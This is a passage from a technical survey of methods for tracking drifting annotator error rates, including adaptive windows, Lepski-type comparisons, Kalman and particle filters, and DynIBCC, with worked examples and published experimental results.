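Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) proved in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* that the cube-root rule applies to every method, not only to simple averaging. They considered a random quantity with k possible outcomes, whose distribution changes by at most Δ in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event) from one observation to the next. The best possible guarantee on the average error is then of order (kΔ)^(1/3), and a window of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) achieves it. Whether two labellers agree is a quantity with two outcomes, so the limit applies even to estimating one pair's current agreement rate. It also holds for the average error over a long stream, not only for the error at unlucky moments.

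This limit is for the worst case, in which all the changes go in the same direction, which is why Mazzetto and Upfal regard a bound on each step as very pessimistic. If a labeller's error rate alternates between 0.10 and 0.11 from item to item, σ is 0.01, and the formula for three labellers gives a window of 23 items, with a standard error of 0.16. Yet an analyst could safely use the entire history, because the average rate of 0.105 is never more than 0.005 from the current rate. If changes partly cancel, so that the difference between past and current rates grows only with the square root of the number of items between them, the error is of order √Δ and falls faster than in the worst case as drift slows.

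Fu and colleagues also used a rolling window with the triplet formula, to label videos and text automatically. They assume a limit Δ on how much the joint distribution of items and true labels changes from one item to the next. A rise in the share of positive items therefore counts as drift even if every labeller stays equally accurate.

The limit on drift, Δ, is stated as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the proof treats it as a total variation distance. These are not interchangeable, since a divergence of 0.0001 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.007. If Δ limits the total variation distance, the error bound has a noise part proportional to 1/√W and a drift part proportional to ΔW^(3/2). Fu and colleagues conclude that a best window exists. Balancing the two parts gives a window of order 1/√Δ and an error of order Δ^(1/4). This guarantee is weaker than the cube-root rule for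 slow drift, because the proof compares the distribution of the whole window with what it would be without drift and assumes the largest possible error wherever the two differ. For Δ = 0.0001 and ignoring constants, the window is about 100 items under this bound and about 460 under the cube-root rule.

In simulations by Fu and colleagues, the rolling window did worse than using all the data when there was little drift and better when there was large periodic drift. They also tested it on four video tasks, using its labels to train a classifier as the frames arrived. This classifier scored 1.1 to 15.7 F1 points higher than one trained on majority votes. On one task, finding interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news, it scored 53.5, compared with 91.9 for a classifier trained offline. Fu and colleagues attribute such gaps between online and offline training to the online classifier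 seeing each frame only once, so these results are of little use for choosing a window.

### One speed, fixed in advance

All these rules for choosing W or λ require the drift speed, which is usually unknown. The analyst can't measure it directly, because each moment provides only one item, which gives almost no information about an error rate. Mazzetto and colleagues call the earlier methods impractical for this reason. Overestimating the drift speed makes the window too short and the estimates too noisy, while underestimating it makes the estimates stale. The example with three labellers suggests that underestimating is the worse mistake.

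A single σ also has to cover every labeller, so the least stable one determines the window for the whole group. In the example, only labeller 1 drifts, and an analyst who knew this could use a much longer window for labellers 2 and 3 without adding bias. The best window can also depend on how often a labeller errs. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) discusses the difficulty of tracking probabilities as different as 0.1 and 0.01 at the same time. On average, a window of 100 items contains ten mistakes by a labeller with an error rate of 0.1 and one by a labeller with a rate of 0.01.

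The speed at which error rates change can also vary. A worker may be steady for months and then lose concentration within twenty items, so a window that suits one period fails in the other. Mazzetto and colleagues tested fixed windows on footage of a tennis match, using six automatic labellers whose names they shuffled about once every thousand frames. No fixed length was consistently good, and the best length changed during the match. They needed the correct labels to see which window was best, so anyone without those labels would have to choose the window from the labellers' agreement alone.

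## Choosing the window when the speed of drift is unknown

With only one item at each moment, the same record of agreement can fit very different amounts of drift. Suppose two labellers agree on 74% of items over a long period. Their underlying agreement rate may have been 74% throughout, with no drift. It may also have drifted enormously, jumping at random between 0% and 100% from item to item, with a 74% chance of being 100% each time. Nobody could tell from the record which of these had happened.

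An analyst can still compare windows with one another. If error rates have been steady, the correlations from the last 100 items and the last 200 differ only by chance, so a gap larger than chance would explain is a sign of change. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) built a general method on this idea in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. Their algorithm checks whether doubling the amount of data can improve a bound on the error, without estimating the drift. This answered a question Hanneke and Yang had left open in 2019, whether an algorithm can choose how much of the past to use without knowing anything about the drift. Mazzetto and colleagues then adapted the idea to annotators in a 2025 AISTATS paper.

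### Doubling until the estimates disagree

For every new item, the algorithm for labellers goes through these steps:

1. Start with r = 1. Compute all pair correlations from the last r items, and again from the last 2r items.
2. Find the pair whose correlation differs most between the two windows.
3. If that difference is at most a threshold, double r and compare again.
4. If the difference is larger, or there are no longer windows left to try, stop and keep the last r items.
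5. Put the correlations from those r items into the triplet formula, using the most strongly correlated pair of other labellers for each person.

The search starts again from r = 1 at the next item, so the window can shrink from thousands of items to a few hundred in one step. The threshold is

(A/√r) × (2β + √½), where A = √(2 ln((2m − 1)n(n − 1)/δ)).

Here n is the number of labellers, m is the number of window lengths the algorithm may try, and δ is the allowed probability of failure at any one item. The term with √½ accounts for the sampling noise in the difference between the two windows, and A makes the allowance large enough for all pairs and all windows at once. The parameter β adds slack, so a larger β makes the algorithm slower to stop.

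Mazzetto and colleagues used m = 20, which allows windows of up to 524,288 items, and set both β and δ to 0.1. With three labellers, A is then 3.94 and the threshold is 3.57/√r:

| Windows compared | Largest difference that counts as noise |
| --- | --- |
| 8 and 16 items | 1.26 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.89 |
| 64 and 128 | 0.45 |
| 256 and 512 | 0.22 |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 and 8,192 | 0.06 |

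The shorter window makes up half of the longer one, so the two correlations cannot differ by more than 1. The algorithm therefore never chooses fewer than 16 items if that many are available. The threshold is also cautious. Without drift, the standard deviation of the difference is at most 0.71/√r, so the algorithm stops only when the difference is at least five standard deviations.

### What the guarantee promises

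Let V_r be the total movement of the error rates over the last r items, counted as in the earlier definition of V. Suppose also that every labeller is right with probability at least ½ + τ. Mazzetto and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated error rate is within

(5Φ/(2τ²)) × min over r of (A/√r + 12V_r)

of the true one. The expression in the last pair of brackets limits the error in the correlations when the analyst uses r items, with one part for noise and one for drift. Someone who knew the drift in advance could choose the r that makes it smallest. The algorithm doesn't know the drift, but its bound is larger only by the factor Φ, which depends on β and on how quickly the windows grow. The theorem assumes nothing about whether error rates drift slowly, jump or stay the same.

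The proof covers two mistakes the algorithm could make. The first is to continue although something has changed. The observed gap was then below the threshold, which is 0.91A/√r for β = 0.1, and noise can have hidden at most another 0.71A/√r. The undetected drift therefore shifts the average correlation by at most 1.61A/√r, about the size of the noise allowance at r items. This can happen at several doublings in a row, but each allowance is only 0.71 times the one before, so they add up to at most 3.4 times the first, and in this sense stopping late is harmless.

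The procedure could also stop at r items when a longer window would have been better, but the longer window's error bound can't be much smaller than the bound for r items. If the gap exceeds the threshold, noise can't explain all of it, so the correlations must have moved by a total of at least βA/√r during the last 2r items. Every longer window on the list contains that movement.

The constants are large. With β = 0.1 and doubling windows, Φ is about 76. According to the paper's analysis, the best choice is β = 0.41 with windows that grow by a factor of 5.8, which would reduce Φ to about 13. If the weakest labeller has an error rate of 0.4, τ is 0.1 and the factor 5/(2τ²) is 250. Even with no drift and the longest window of 524,288 items, the theorem then guarantees only that the estimated error rates are off by less than about 100, which is uninformative because error rates lie between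 0 and 1.

The rule does much better than its bound. When the earlier labellers have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and labeller 1's rises by 0.00001 per item, the best window is 2,300 items, with a typical error of 0.020. Without the drift speed, the algorithm would stop at 8,192 items if we ignore the noise in its comparisons, and its estimate for labeller 1 would typically be off by 0.042, about twice as much. Not knowing the speed matters less when nothing drifts, because the algorithm then almost always settles on the longest window available. For records of up to a million items, that window covers more than half of the record, so the standard error is at most 1.41 times what the whole record would give.

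### How long a change goes undetected

Mazzetto and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated labels from three labellers. At any time, two of them had an error rate of 0.1 and the third had 0.4. The stream consisted of blocks of 5,000, 10,000 and 5,000 items, and a different labeller had the 0.4 error rate in each block. Averaged over ten runs, the chosen window shrank after each change and the estimates moved to the new error rates, though with a delay.

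We can work out this delay from the threshold. Suppose labeller 2 replaces labeller 3 as the weak one. The reliabilities change from 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, so C_12 falls from 0.64 to 0.16 and C_13 rises from 0.16 to 0.64. Both change by 0.48, while C_23 stays at 0.16.

After s new items, a window of r items (with r at least s) contains a share s/r of new data, and a window of 2r items contains half that share. Without noise, their correlations differ by

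0.48 × (s/r − s/(2r)) = 0.24s/r.

The difference is largest when s = r, where it is at most 0.24. It can exceed the threshold of 3.57/√r only if r is above 222, so 256 is the first window length at which the swap can be detected. The threshold at that length is 0.223, and the difference exceeds it when s reaches 239.

The algorithm then loses track of the swap for a while. As more new items arrive, the older half of the 512-item window fills with new data too, and the two windows become alike again. From about 274 to 336 items after the swap, that comparison no longer shows a large gap, and the next one, between 512 and 1,024 items, doesn't show one yet. The algorithm therefore goes back to its longest window. After the first swap, the noise-free calculation gives:

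| Items since the swap | Window chosen | Share of old items | Labeller 2 (true rate 0.40) | Labeller 3 (true rate 0.10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 238 | 4,096 | 94% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 239 | 256 | 7% | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 93% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 337 | 512 | 34% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 600 | 512 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 690 | 1,024 | 33% | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Sampling noise makes these times approximate. At 256 items, it changes the difference between the windows by about 0.04, so in a single run the first detection can come several dozen items earlier or not until about item 337.

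The last row shows why the published estimates also fluctuate in the middle of a block. Whenever the window doubles, it briefly includes items from before the swap. Mazzetto and colleagues describe the resulting error as small, but by this calculation labeller 3's estimate would jump from 0.10 to 0.25 and then take over 300 items to recover.

The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. If J is the largest change in any pair correlation, the algorithm needs a window of more than (7.15/J)² items to detect it:

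| Change | J | Items until detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three perfect labellers starts guessing | 1.00 | 58 |
| The swap in the simulation | 0.48 | 239 |
| Labeller 1 goes from 0.10 to 0.15, the others stay at 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.06 | about 15,000 |

So a lapse of twenty items, like worker 1004's in the photograph data, would go undetected even in the first of these groups. In the last row, labeller 1's estimate can be off by almost 0.05 for thousands of items, about eight times the standard error of a 16,384-item window. The claim that undetected drift is no larger than the noise holds only for the noise allowance in the proof, which is larger than the noise an analyst would typically see.

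A smaller β shortens the delay. Although β = 0.41 gives the best theoretical guarantee, detecting the swap with it would take about 800 items instead of 239. Mazzetto and colleagues chose the smaller value for their experiments.

### Photographs and tennis matches

The simulation measured only the estimated error rates, and it could hardly have shown an improvement in the labels. When two labellers each have an error rate of 0.1 and the third has 0.4, the best weighted vote is the same as a plain majority vote, because it follows the two good labellers when they agree and the third when they don't.

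A test with animal photographs did score the labels. The task was to tell horses and sheep from giraffes and bobcats. Six image classifiers, trained on other animals to recognise attributes such as spots or black colouring, served as the labellers. Mazzetto and colleagues created drift by changing the mix of animals every 4,000 photographs. Horses and giraffes were nine times as common as sheep and bobcats in the first block, nine times rarer in the second, and so on for five blocks. The shares of correct labels, averaged over three runs, were:

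| Method | Correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| Adaptive window | 62.5% |
| Last 1,024 items (best fixed window) | 62.3% |
| Last 2,048 items | 61.6% |
| Last 512 items | 61.4% |
| Majority vote | 60.6% |
| Last 4,096 items | 59.3% |
| Last 64 items | 59.2% |
| All past items | 55.5% |

The results for the adaptive window and the best fixed window are within each other's margin of error, but the adaptive method doesn't need hindsight to choose a length. Only four of the 14 fixed lengths between 2 and 16,384 beat the majority vote, and an analyst without the answers couldn't have known which. Short fixed windows did better just after a change in the mix and long ones did better towards the end of a block, so even the best fixed length is a compromise. Still, the gain over the majority vote is less than two percentage points.

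Results were similar on the tennis footage mentioned earlier. When the researchers shuffled the labellers' names, long fixed windows became less accurate, while the adaptive method chose shorter windows and did about as well as the best fixed one. Without shuffling, long windows worked well, and the adaptive method again roughly matched the best fixed window. Its voting weights showed no sudden changes, which suggests that the labellers' relative accuracy hardly drifted. Tests on television commercials and basketball videos gave similar results.

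The method's clearest benefits therefore come from experiments in which the researchers introduced the drift themselves. These show that it can follow abrupt changes in automatic labellers, but none tested people who tire or learn. Their error rates usually change by a few percentage points, and by the calculation above, the algorithm could take thousands of items to detect changes of that size.

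Video also violates the theory's assumption that items are independent. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a labeller who misjudges one frame will probably misjudge the next, and 256 frames contain less information than 256 unrelated photographs. Correlations from neighbouring windows can then differ by more than the threshold allows even when no error rate has changed.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, raise a more general objection to this kind of experiment. They argue that the drift an algorithm detects depends on how it splits the data into windows, that real data rarely come with a record of when drift happened, and that better predictions don't prove that the algorithm detected drift. When neighbouring items are similar, retraining often on recent data helps even if no drift is detected. On a stream of electricity prices, predicting that each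 label would equal the previous one was right 84.8% of the time. A simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time, or 82.4% if it was reset whenever a detector signalled drift. On a stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes, detectors did help the same classifier, raising its accuracy from 53.6% to as much as 63.2%.

This objection is weaker against the doubling rule than against methods that report when drift occurs. The rule only has to find a window whose error is close to the best available, not the moment of change, and the theorem covers that. The objection still applies to the experiments, since a method can match the best fixed window without having identified any real change.

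### Conditions on labels and labellers

The algorithm handles only two possible labels. With more labels, an analyst could run it once for each label to decide whether an item has that label. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that this approach has no guarantee and that the answers from separate runs may contradict each other.

Every labeller must also do better than chance at all times, because the algorithm takes the positive square root in the triplet formula and omits the step of Triangular Estimation that finds the signs. Bonald and Combes require only an average error rate below ½. If a labeller's error rate rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the algorithm would still estimate it at 0.3 once the window contained only new data, and would give the labeller's votes a positive weight even though most of them were wrong.

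The basic version assumes that every labeller labels every item. In the video tests, the automatic labellers sometimes abstained, and the researchers replaced each missing vote with a coin toss. This makes labellers who abstain look less reliable than they are. A labeller who answers half of the items with an error rate of 0.1 appears to have an error rate of 0.3, because half of their recorded votes are random. Their weight in the vote drops from 2.20 to 0.85 on the items they answered, and their coin tosses get the same weight on the items they skipped. Counting only the items that both labellers in a pair answered, as Triangular Estimation does, would avoid this, but the noise allowance would then have to reflect the smaller number of shared items.

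Finally, the pair with the largest change determines the window for everyone. If one of fifty labellers suddenly gets worse, the other 49 lose their older data as well. Using a single drift speed σ has the same weakness, but here it lasts only as long as the change remains visible.

Memory and computing time are rarely a problem. The algorithm needs to store only as many items as its longest window holds. When a new item arrives, the algorithm can update each window's correlations by adding that item and removing the oldest one. Errors don't accumulate either, since an estimate never depends on items outside the longest window.

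### Lepski's method and its descendants

According to *Parameter tuning in pointwise adaptation using a propagation approach* (2009), Lepski proposed the first procedure for comparing estimates from windows of different sizes in 1990. A typical use is to estimate the height of an unknown curve at one point by averaging noisy measurements nearby. A wide neighbourhood reduces noise but blurs the curve, and the best width depends on the curve's unknown smoothness. Lepski's method chooses the widest neighbourhood whose estimate agrees, within the noise, with the estimates from all narrower ones. When error rates change over time, the neighbourhood is a window of recent items, which extends only into the past.

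Financial statisticians made this step from space to time long before anyone applied it to labellers, because they wanted to estimate how strongly a price currently fluctuates. *Statistical inference for time-inhomogeneous volatility models* selects the longest recent period in which no part gives a significantly different estimate from the rest. *Multiscale local change point detection with applications to value-at-risk* (2009) starts from the shortest period and extends it until a test finds a point where the fluctuations changed. In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang (2023) call their version "expansion until proven guilty" and apply it to nurse staffing, using records of emergency visits in New York. Decisions based on data more than six months old cost twice as much as decisions based on the previous week alone. Their adaptive window cost 3% to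 64% less than the alternatives they tried.

Lepski's method compares each window with all smaller ones, while the algorithm for labellers compares only neighbours. Suppose we made all the comparisons in the simulated swap, keeping the same form of threshold but raising it to cover the additional ones. Without noise, the window would shrink to 512 items about 206 items after the swap and stay there until about item 650. This would prevent the return to the 4,096-item window, because that window clearly disagrees with the latest 256 items even while each window agrees with its neighbour. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) takes a similar approach to a related problem, comparing each new window on its list with all the earlier ones.

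Methods of this kind replace one unknown setting, the window length, with several others. *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* (2024) answers this objection to Lepski's method by arguing that the new settings describe how the method should behave, such as how often its guarantee may fail, and not an unknown fact about the data. That argument is fair for δ but less convincing for β, because changing β raised the delay in the simulated swap from 239 items to about 800.

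The 2009 paper on tuning calls the choice of thresholds a serious problem and suggests setting them according to how the procedure behaves in a simple case. An analyst could simulate labellers with constant error rates and lower the threshold until the algorithm began to shorten its window too often. A threshold of three standard deviations instead of five would detect the simulated swap after about 100 items but would cause more false alarms.

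Another way to reduce the threshold is to estimate the noise from the variance of the data in each window instead of assuming the worst case, as Han, Huang and Wang (2024) do in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. For two labellers who are each wrong on 1% of items, the agreement scores vary so little that the main part of the noise allowance would shrink by a factor of about 3.6. Han and colleagues proved that their method reaches the cube-root rate for steady drift without knowing its speed, and that after a sudden change it does about as well as using all the data since that change, apart from logarithmic factors.

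The theorem applies to the mean of any bounded quantity, including the product of two labels, so an analyst could choose a separate window for each pair of labellers. One labeller's drift would then shorten only the windows for pairs that include that labeller. But the triplet formula would combine correlations from different periods. If labellers 2 and 3 are steady, labeller 1's drift cancels out of the estimates for labellers 2 and 3 only if both correlations with labeller 1 come from the same window.

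The accuracy an analyst loses by not knowing the best choice varies from problem to problem. *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* calls this loss the adaptation price. *Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* (2019) covers the case where each observation may come from a different distribution, as with drifting labellers, and there Lepski's method multiplies the error bound by six. In the worked example with steady drift, the factor for labellers was about two, far below the theoretical 76.

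More recent work has extended adaptive windows to other tasks. Mazzetto, Ceccarello and colleagues (2025), in *Center-Based Approximation of a Drifting Distribution*, summarise a changing stream by a few representative points. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) deals with repeated choices between options whose payoffs rise and fall in cycles. Its algorithm also uses a series of doubling windows, but it starts from the longest and picks the shortest window whose best option has consistently matched that of the longest. This suits choosing the option that is best on average over a whole cycle, because a short window would mostly reflect the current phase. Similarly, if labellers tire every afternoon and recover overnight, deciding whom to keep on the project requires a window that covers whole days, even though weighting their votes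 on the next item requires their current error rates.

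## Tracking reliability with an explicit model of change

Using a window requires an assumption only about how long old labels stay useful. The alternative is to assume how the error rate changes, for example in small random steps, and keep a probability distribution over its current value. Navigation software tracks a vehicle between noisy position readings in the same way. Annotation research has seldom taken this approach. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) found that most annotator models assume constant performance and so leave out learning and fatigue.

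### Predict, then update

Suppose an analyst believes that labeller 1's error rate is about 0.10, give or take 0.02. Each new item then requires two steps:

1. Predict. The error rate may have moved since the last item, so the analyst widens the distribution. If rises and falls are equally likely, the best guess stays at 0.10 but the margin grows.
2. Update. The new label makes some error rates more plausible and others less, and the analyst shifts probability accordingly.

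The Kalman filter is the standard version for quantities that take random steps. To see how it works, assume for the moment that the analyst has the correct answers and records 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label. The update is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (record − old estimate).

The gain K is the variance of the predicted error rate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of a single record. At the start the analyst knows little, so K is large and the estimate moves quickly. Later, K settles at about s/v, where s is the typical step size and v is the standard deviation of one record, after which the formula is an exponentially weighted average with forgetting factor λ = K. The average that Bonald and Combes use is therefore also a filter for a random walk. For a pair of labellers who agree on 74% of items, their setting of 0.03 is the right gain if the agreement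 rate changes in random steps of about 0.013 per item.

For an error rate near 0.1, v is 0.3. If the step size s is 0.001, the gain is 0.0033 and the typical error is √(sv), or 0.017. The typical error follows the square-root rule mentioned earlier, rather than the cube-root rule, because the steps partly cancel.

### A cloud of guesses, and a choice of whom to ask

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, applied this idea to labellers without an answer key. They assume that a labeller's accuracy at each step is the previous accuracy plus a random change, and they track it with a variant of the particle filter. A particle filter represents a distribution by many weighted guesses, or particles:

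1. Start with, say, a thousand guesses of the labeller's error rate, all with equal weight.
2. Before each item, add a separate random step to every guess.
3. When the labeller answers, multiply each guess's weight by the probability of that answer if the guess were correct.
4. Use the weighted average of the guesses as the current estimate.
5. When a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, duplicate those and delete the rest.

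The third step works even when nobody knows the truth. Suppose the other labellers' answers make +1 the correct label with probability 0.9, and this labeller answers −1. If the labeller's error rate is p, that answer had probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). With only three guesses, the weights change as follows:

| Guessed error rate | Weight before | Probability of answering −1 | Weight after | Weight after, if +1 were certain |
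| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The estimated error rate rises from 0.23 to 0.28. It would rise to 0.30 if the correct answer were known, so uncertainty about the answer makes the update smaller.

Donmez and colleagues then use the estimated accuracies to decide whom to ask about the next item. This saves money, but the filter gets no new data on annotators who aren't asked, so it can only keep widening their distributions. With random steps of 0.01, a hundred items without an answer add about 0.1 to the uncertainty. The mean estimate hardly moves, so a rule that always picks the annotator with the highest mean could overlook someone whose accuracy has recovered. A rule that also uses the spread would eventually select that person again.

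Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracks the true accuracies quite well, needs only a moderate number of labels, and significantly outperforms a majority vote of all labellers. But the majority vote is a weak baseline. Fixed weights alone cut the error from 20.8% to 10% in the earlier group of A, B and C, so beating it doesn't show how much the tracking contributed. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, add that the evidence comes entirely from simulation. They also object to the assumption that every worker follows the same simple random walk, which doesn't match the real workers they examined.

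### Error tables that drift

*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) presents DynIBCC, which extends a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's model by letting each labeller's whole confusion matrix change over time. Each labeller starts with a few pseudo-counts (imaginary observations), which keep the estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1 when there are few real labels.

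The random walk takes place on the logit scale, where a probability π becomes ln(π/(1 − π)). This keeps every probability between 0 and 1. A step of 0.1 on this scale moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.011. With two labels and a single error rate p for each labeller, the logit of a labeller's accuracy is ln((1 − p)/p), which is also the labeller's weight in the best weighted vote, so the model amounts to a random walk on the voting weights.

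The forward pass goes through a labeller's answers in order. A labeller with pseudo-counts of 2 mistakes and 18 correct answers has an estimated error rate of 0.10. The predict step adds variance on the logit scale. Adding 0.1, for example, has the same effect as shrinking both counts by 15%, to about 1.7 and 15.3. If the next answer is a mistake, the first count rises to 2.7 and the estimate to 0.150. Without the predict step, the counts would be 3 and 18 and the estimate 0.143. Assuming that the error rate changes therefore gradually reduces the weight of old labels. Since the true labels are unknown, the method uses their estimated probabilities instead.

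Simpson and colleagues recalculate the amount of forgetting after each answer. They compare the variance π(1 − π) of the labeller's output before and after the update. If it has risen, they add the increase to the random walk at the next step; otherwise they add nothing. In the example, the mistake raises this variance from 0.090 to 0.128, so the next predict step adds 0.038, whereas a correct answer would have added nothing.

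This rule tends to detect a decline in a labeller's accuracy sooner than an improvement. If one labeller's error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and another's falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and both have the same total pseudo-count, then immediately after the change the rule adds about 24 times as much variance per answer for the first labeller, because that labeller's mistakes are more frequent and each one is more surprising.

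After the forward pass, a backward pass runs from the last answer to the first and corrects each estimate using later answers. The algorithm then re-estimates the true labels, using each labeller's error table from the time they judged the item, and repeats both passes until the results converge.

The model measures time by the number of answers a labeller has given. This suits changes caused by practice or tiredness, but it treats a volunteer's three-month absence as a single step. The model can also handle people who judge an item more than once, as one anaesthetist did in Dawid and Skene's data. Simpson and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the repeated judgements as independent if the person judged many other items in between.

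They tried the model on Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project in which volunteers looked at images of possible exploding stars. A volunteer's answers produced a score of −1 (very unlikely to be a supernova), 1 (possibly) or 3 (very likely). Simpson and colleagues plotted the changing error tables of four volunteers, who had each classified between 20,869 and 29,651 candidates:

- One drifted early on and later only fluctuated slightly.
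- Another moved steadily away from giving a score of 3, for supernovae and other objects alike.
- A third changed markedly late in the record when judging objects that were not supernovae, then returned to roughly the old pattern.
- The fourth changed little at first, then shifted suddenly on the same kind of object and stayed fairly stable.

Some of this movement is not drift. The earliest changes partly reflect the estimates moving away from the pseudo-counts, and small fluctuations may come from a run of easy images. Simpson and colleagues treat only sustained later changes as signs that volunteers behaved differently or were shown different information. Estimates for real supernovae are also based on much less data. In one of their analyses, volunteers gave 5,134 scores to supernovae and 48,791 to other objects.

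The researchers also grouped volunteers by the similarity of their error tables. The group whose scoring came closest to what the project's designers wanted was the last to appear, after 26,558 observations. Volunteers may have learned, but the designers were also changing the website and its instructions at the time.

These results describe how people changed but don't show whether tracking the changes gave better labels. The paper tested accuracy with the static version of the model, on 963 images with answers from 1,705 volunteers. The static model ranked supernovae above other objects far better than the volunteers' average score did. In each round of the test, the model was also given the correct answers for four fifths of the images.

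### Smoothing, step size and guarantees

A filter lags behind a changing labeller just as a window does. With a gain of 0.0033, its data are about 300 items old on average, so if the error rate rises by 0.0001 per item, the estimate is too low by 0.03. A backward pass largely removes this lag in the middle of the record, because it averages labels from before and after each item and steady drift cancels out. This smoothing also reduces noise. If the error rate really follows a random walk with steps of 0.001, smoothing lowers the estimate's typical error from 0.017 to 0.012, still assuming known answers. It helps an analyst who is cleaning a finished data set, but it can't improve a live estimate because the newest item has no later labels.

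Assuming a law of motion doesn't remove the need to know the speed of change. The assumed step size determines the gain, and the gain determines how much of the past counts. For a labeller with an error rate of 0.1, checked against known answers, the settled filter behaves as follows:

| Assumed step per item | Window with the same noise | Standard error if nothing changes | Items needed to cover half of a sudden jump |
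| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 600 | 0.012 | 208 |
| 0.005 | 120 | 0.027 | 42 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 0.055 | 10 |

A noise setting that suits slow practice effects adapts far too slowly when a different person takes over an account, while one that detects the new person quickly makes a steady labeller's error rates appear to change. DynIBCC avoids a single fixed setting by estimating the noise as it goes, but it reacts to individual surprising answers and cannot test whether a lasting change has happened.

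*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) tests sudden change by randomly reassigning noise levels among annotators at each of four steps and updating its estimate of how valuable each annotator's data is. Image classifiers trained without these updates were consistently less accurate. The experiment supports updating the estimates, but doesn't compare an explicit model of change with a window of recent data.

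An explicit model also keeps a separate distribution for each labeller, so one person's lapse doesn't force the analyst to discard old data about everyone else, as it does with the doubling rule. Handling more than two possible labels requires only a larger error table, and a missing answer leads to no update. Unlike the doubling rule, DynIBCC can also track a labeller whose error rate rises above ½, provided the others still identify the truth.

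The main disadvantage is that DynIBCC has no guarantee comparable to the theorem of Mazzetto and colleagues, which holds whether error rates change gradually, jump or stay constant, although its constants are too large to be useful in practice. DynIBCC produces a margin of error for every labeller at every moment, but those margins rely on error rates changing roughly as the model assumes. They also depend on several approximations and, like the results of EM, on starting values. None of these papers compares a filter with a well-chosen window on the same human labels, so the choice between them rests mostly on theory.

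### Methods that see who was right

Tracking is easier when the analyst finds out afterwards whether a labeller was right. Jung and colleagues use a worker's past record of right and wrong answers to predict whether the next one will be right. They put the probability of a correct answer on the logit scale and assume that this value, x, moves according to

x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + noise.

With c = 0 and φ = 1, the model is a random walk. If φ is between −1 and 1, the worker instead has a usual level, c/(1 − φ), to which x tends to return. For example, if c = 0.1, φ = 0.9 and a worker starts with a 27% chance of being right, then without noise the chance rises to 58% after ten answers and levels off at 73%. A negative φ describes someone who tends to alternate between right and wrong answers. A lapse that passes, like worker 1004's in the photograph data, fits a model with a usual level. When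 a different person takes over an account, there is no reason to expect x to return to the old level.

Jung and colleagues tested the model on workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They analysed 63 sequences averaging 163 judgements each, fitted the model to the first ten judgements in each and predicted the rest one at a time. On a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, the model predicted better than a worker's running accuracy (the share of correct answers so far) for all but seven workers. But running accuracy gives old and recent answers equal weight, so this doesn't show that the model would beat an average over the last fifty answers.

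Their figures for label quality also need care. The model reached an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for running accuracy and 0.59 for the workers' original labels, but the 0.79 leaves out every case in which the predicted probability lay between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas the 0.59 includes all labels. In a separate test of how well the model predicted workers' answers, skipping uncertain cases raised accuracy from 0.65 to as much as 0.82.

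Mou and colleagues use outcomes for a different decision: whether a classifier should label an image itself or hand it to a person. Their system includes a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier items forward. It also receives the person's most recent known result, right or wrong, but only for images it handed over. The people in the main experiment were simulations whose accuracy followed the curves of the three CIFAR-10H workers described earlier, compressed into sequences of 50 images. The comparison was a system that ignores time:

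| Worker | Accuracy of the time-blind system | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 454 | 90.4% | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

Most of the gain remained without feedback because the system had learned each worker's accuracy curve in training and could predict from an image's position in the sequence when the worker would do badly. A simpler version, with a separate rule for each of the 50 positions and no feedback, did about equally well, with gains of 3.5, 2.0 and 0.9 points. Feedback helped more when the simulated worker departed from the learned pattern. It added 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in worker 454's accuracy.

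Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' real answers, which gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per worker, the 0.8-point gain could be chance. The replay confirms that the simulation wasn't too simple, since real workers also find some images harder than others. It doesn't show that the same person would follow the same curve in another session, because the training curves came from the replayed answers.

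A learned pattern of change is useful only if it repeats from session to session. If workers reliably decline after 120 photographs, a project could measure the decline once with gold questions and build it into the predict step of later sessions, where the answers are unknown. That step would then lower the estimated reliability as well as widen its margin of error. If the pattern differs between sessions, only fresh evidence helps, and a system that rarely asks a person gets little of it. Mou and colleagues point out that such a system can't notice when the person recovers, and suggest occasionally giving the person an item to check whether they have.

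## When labellers make the same mistakes

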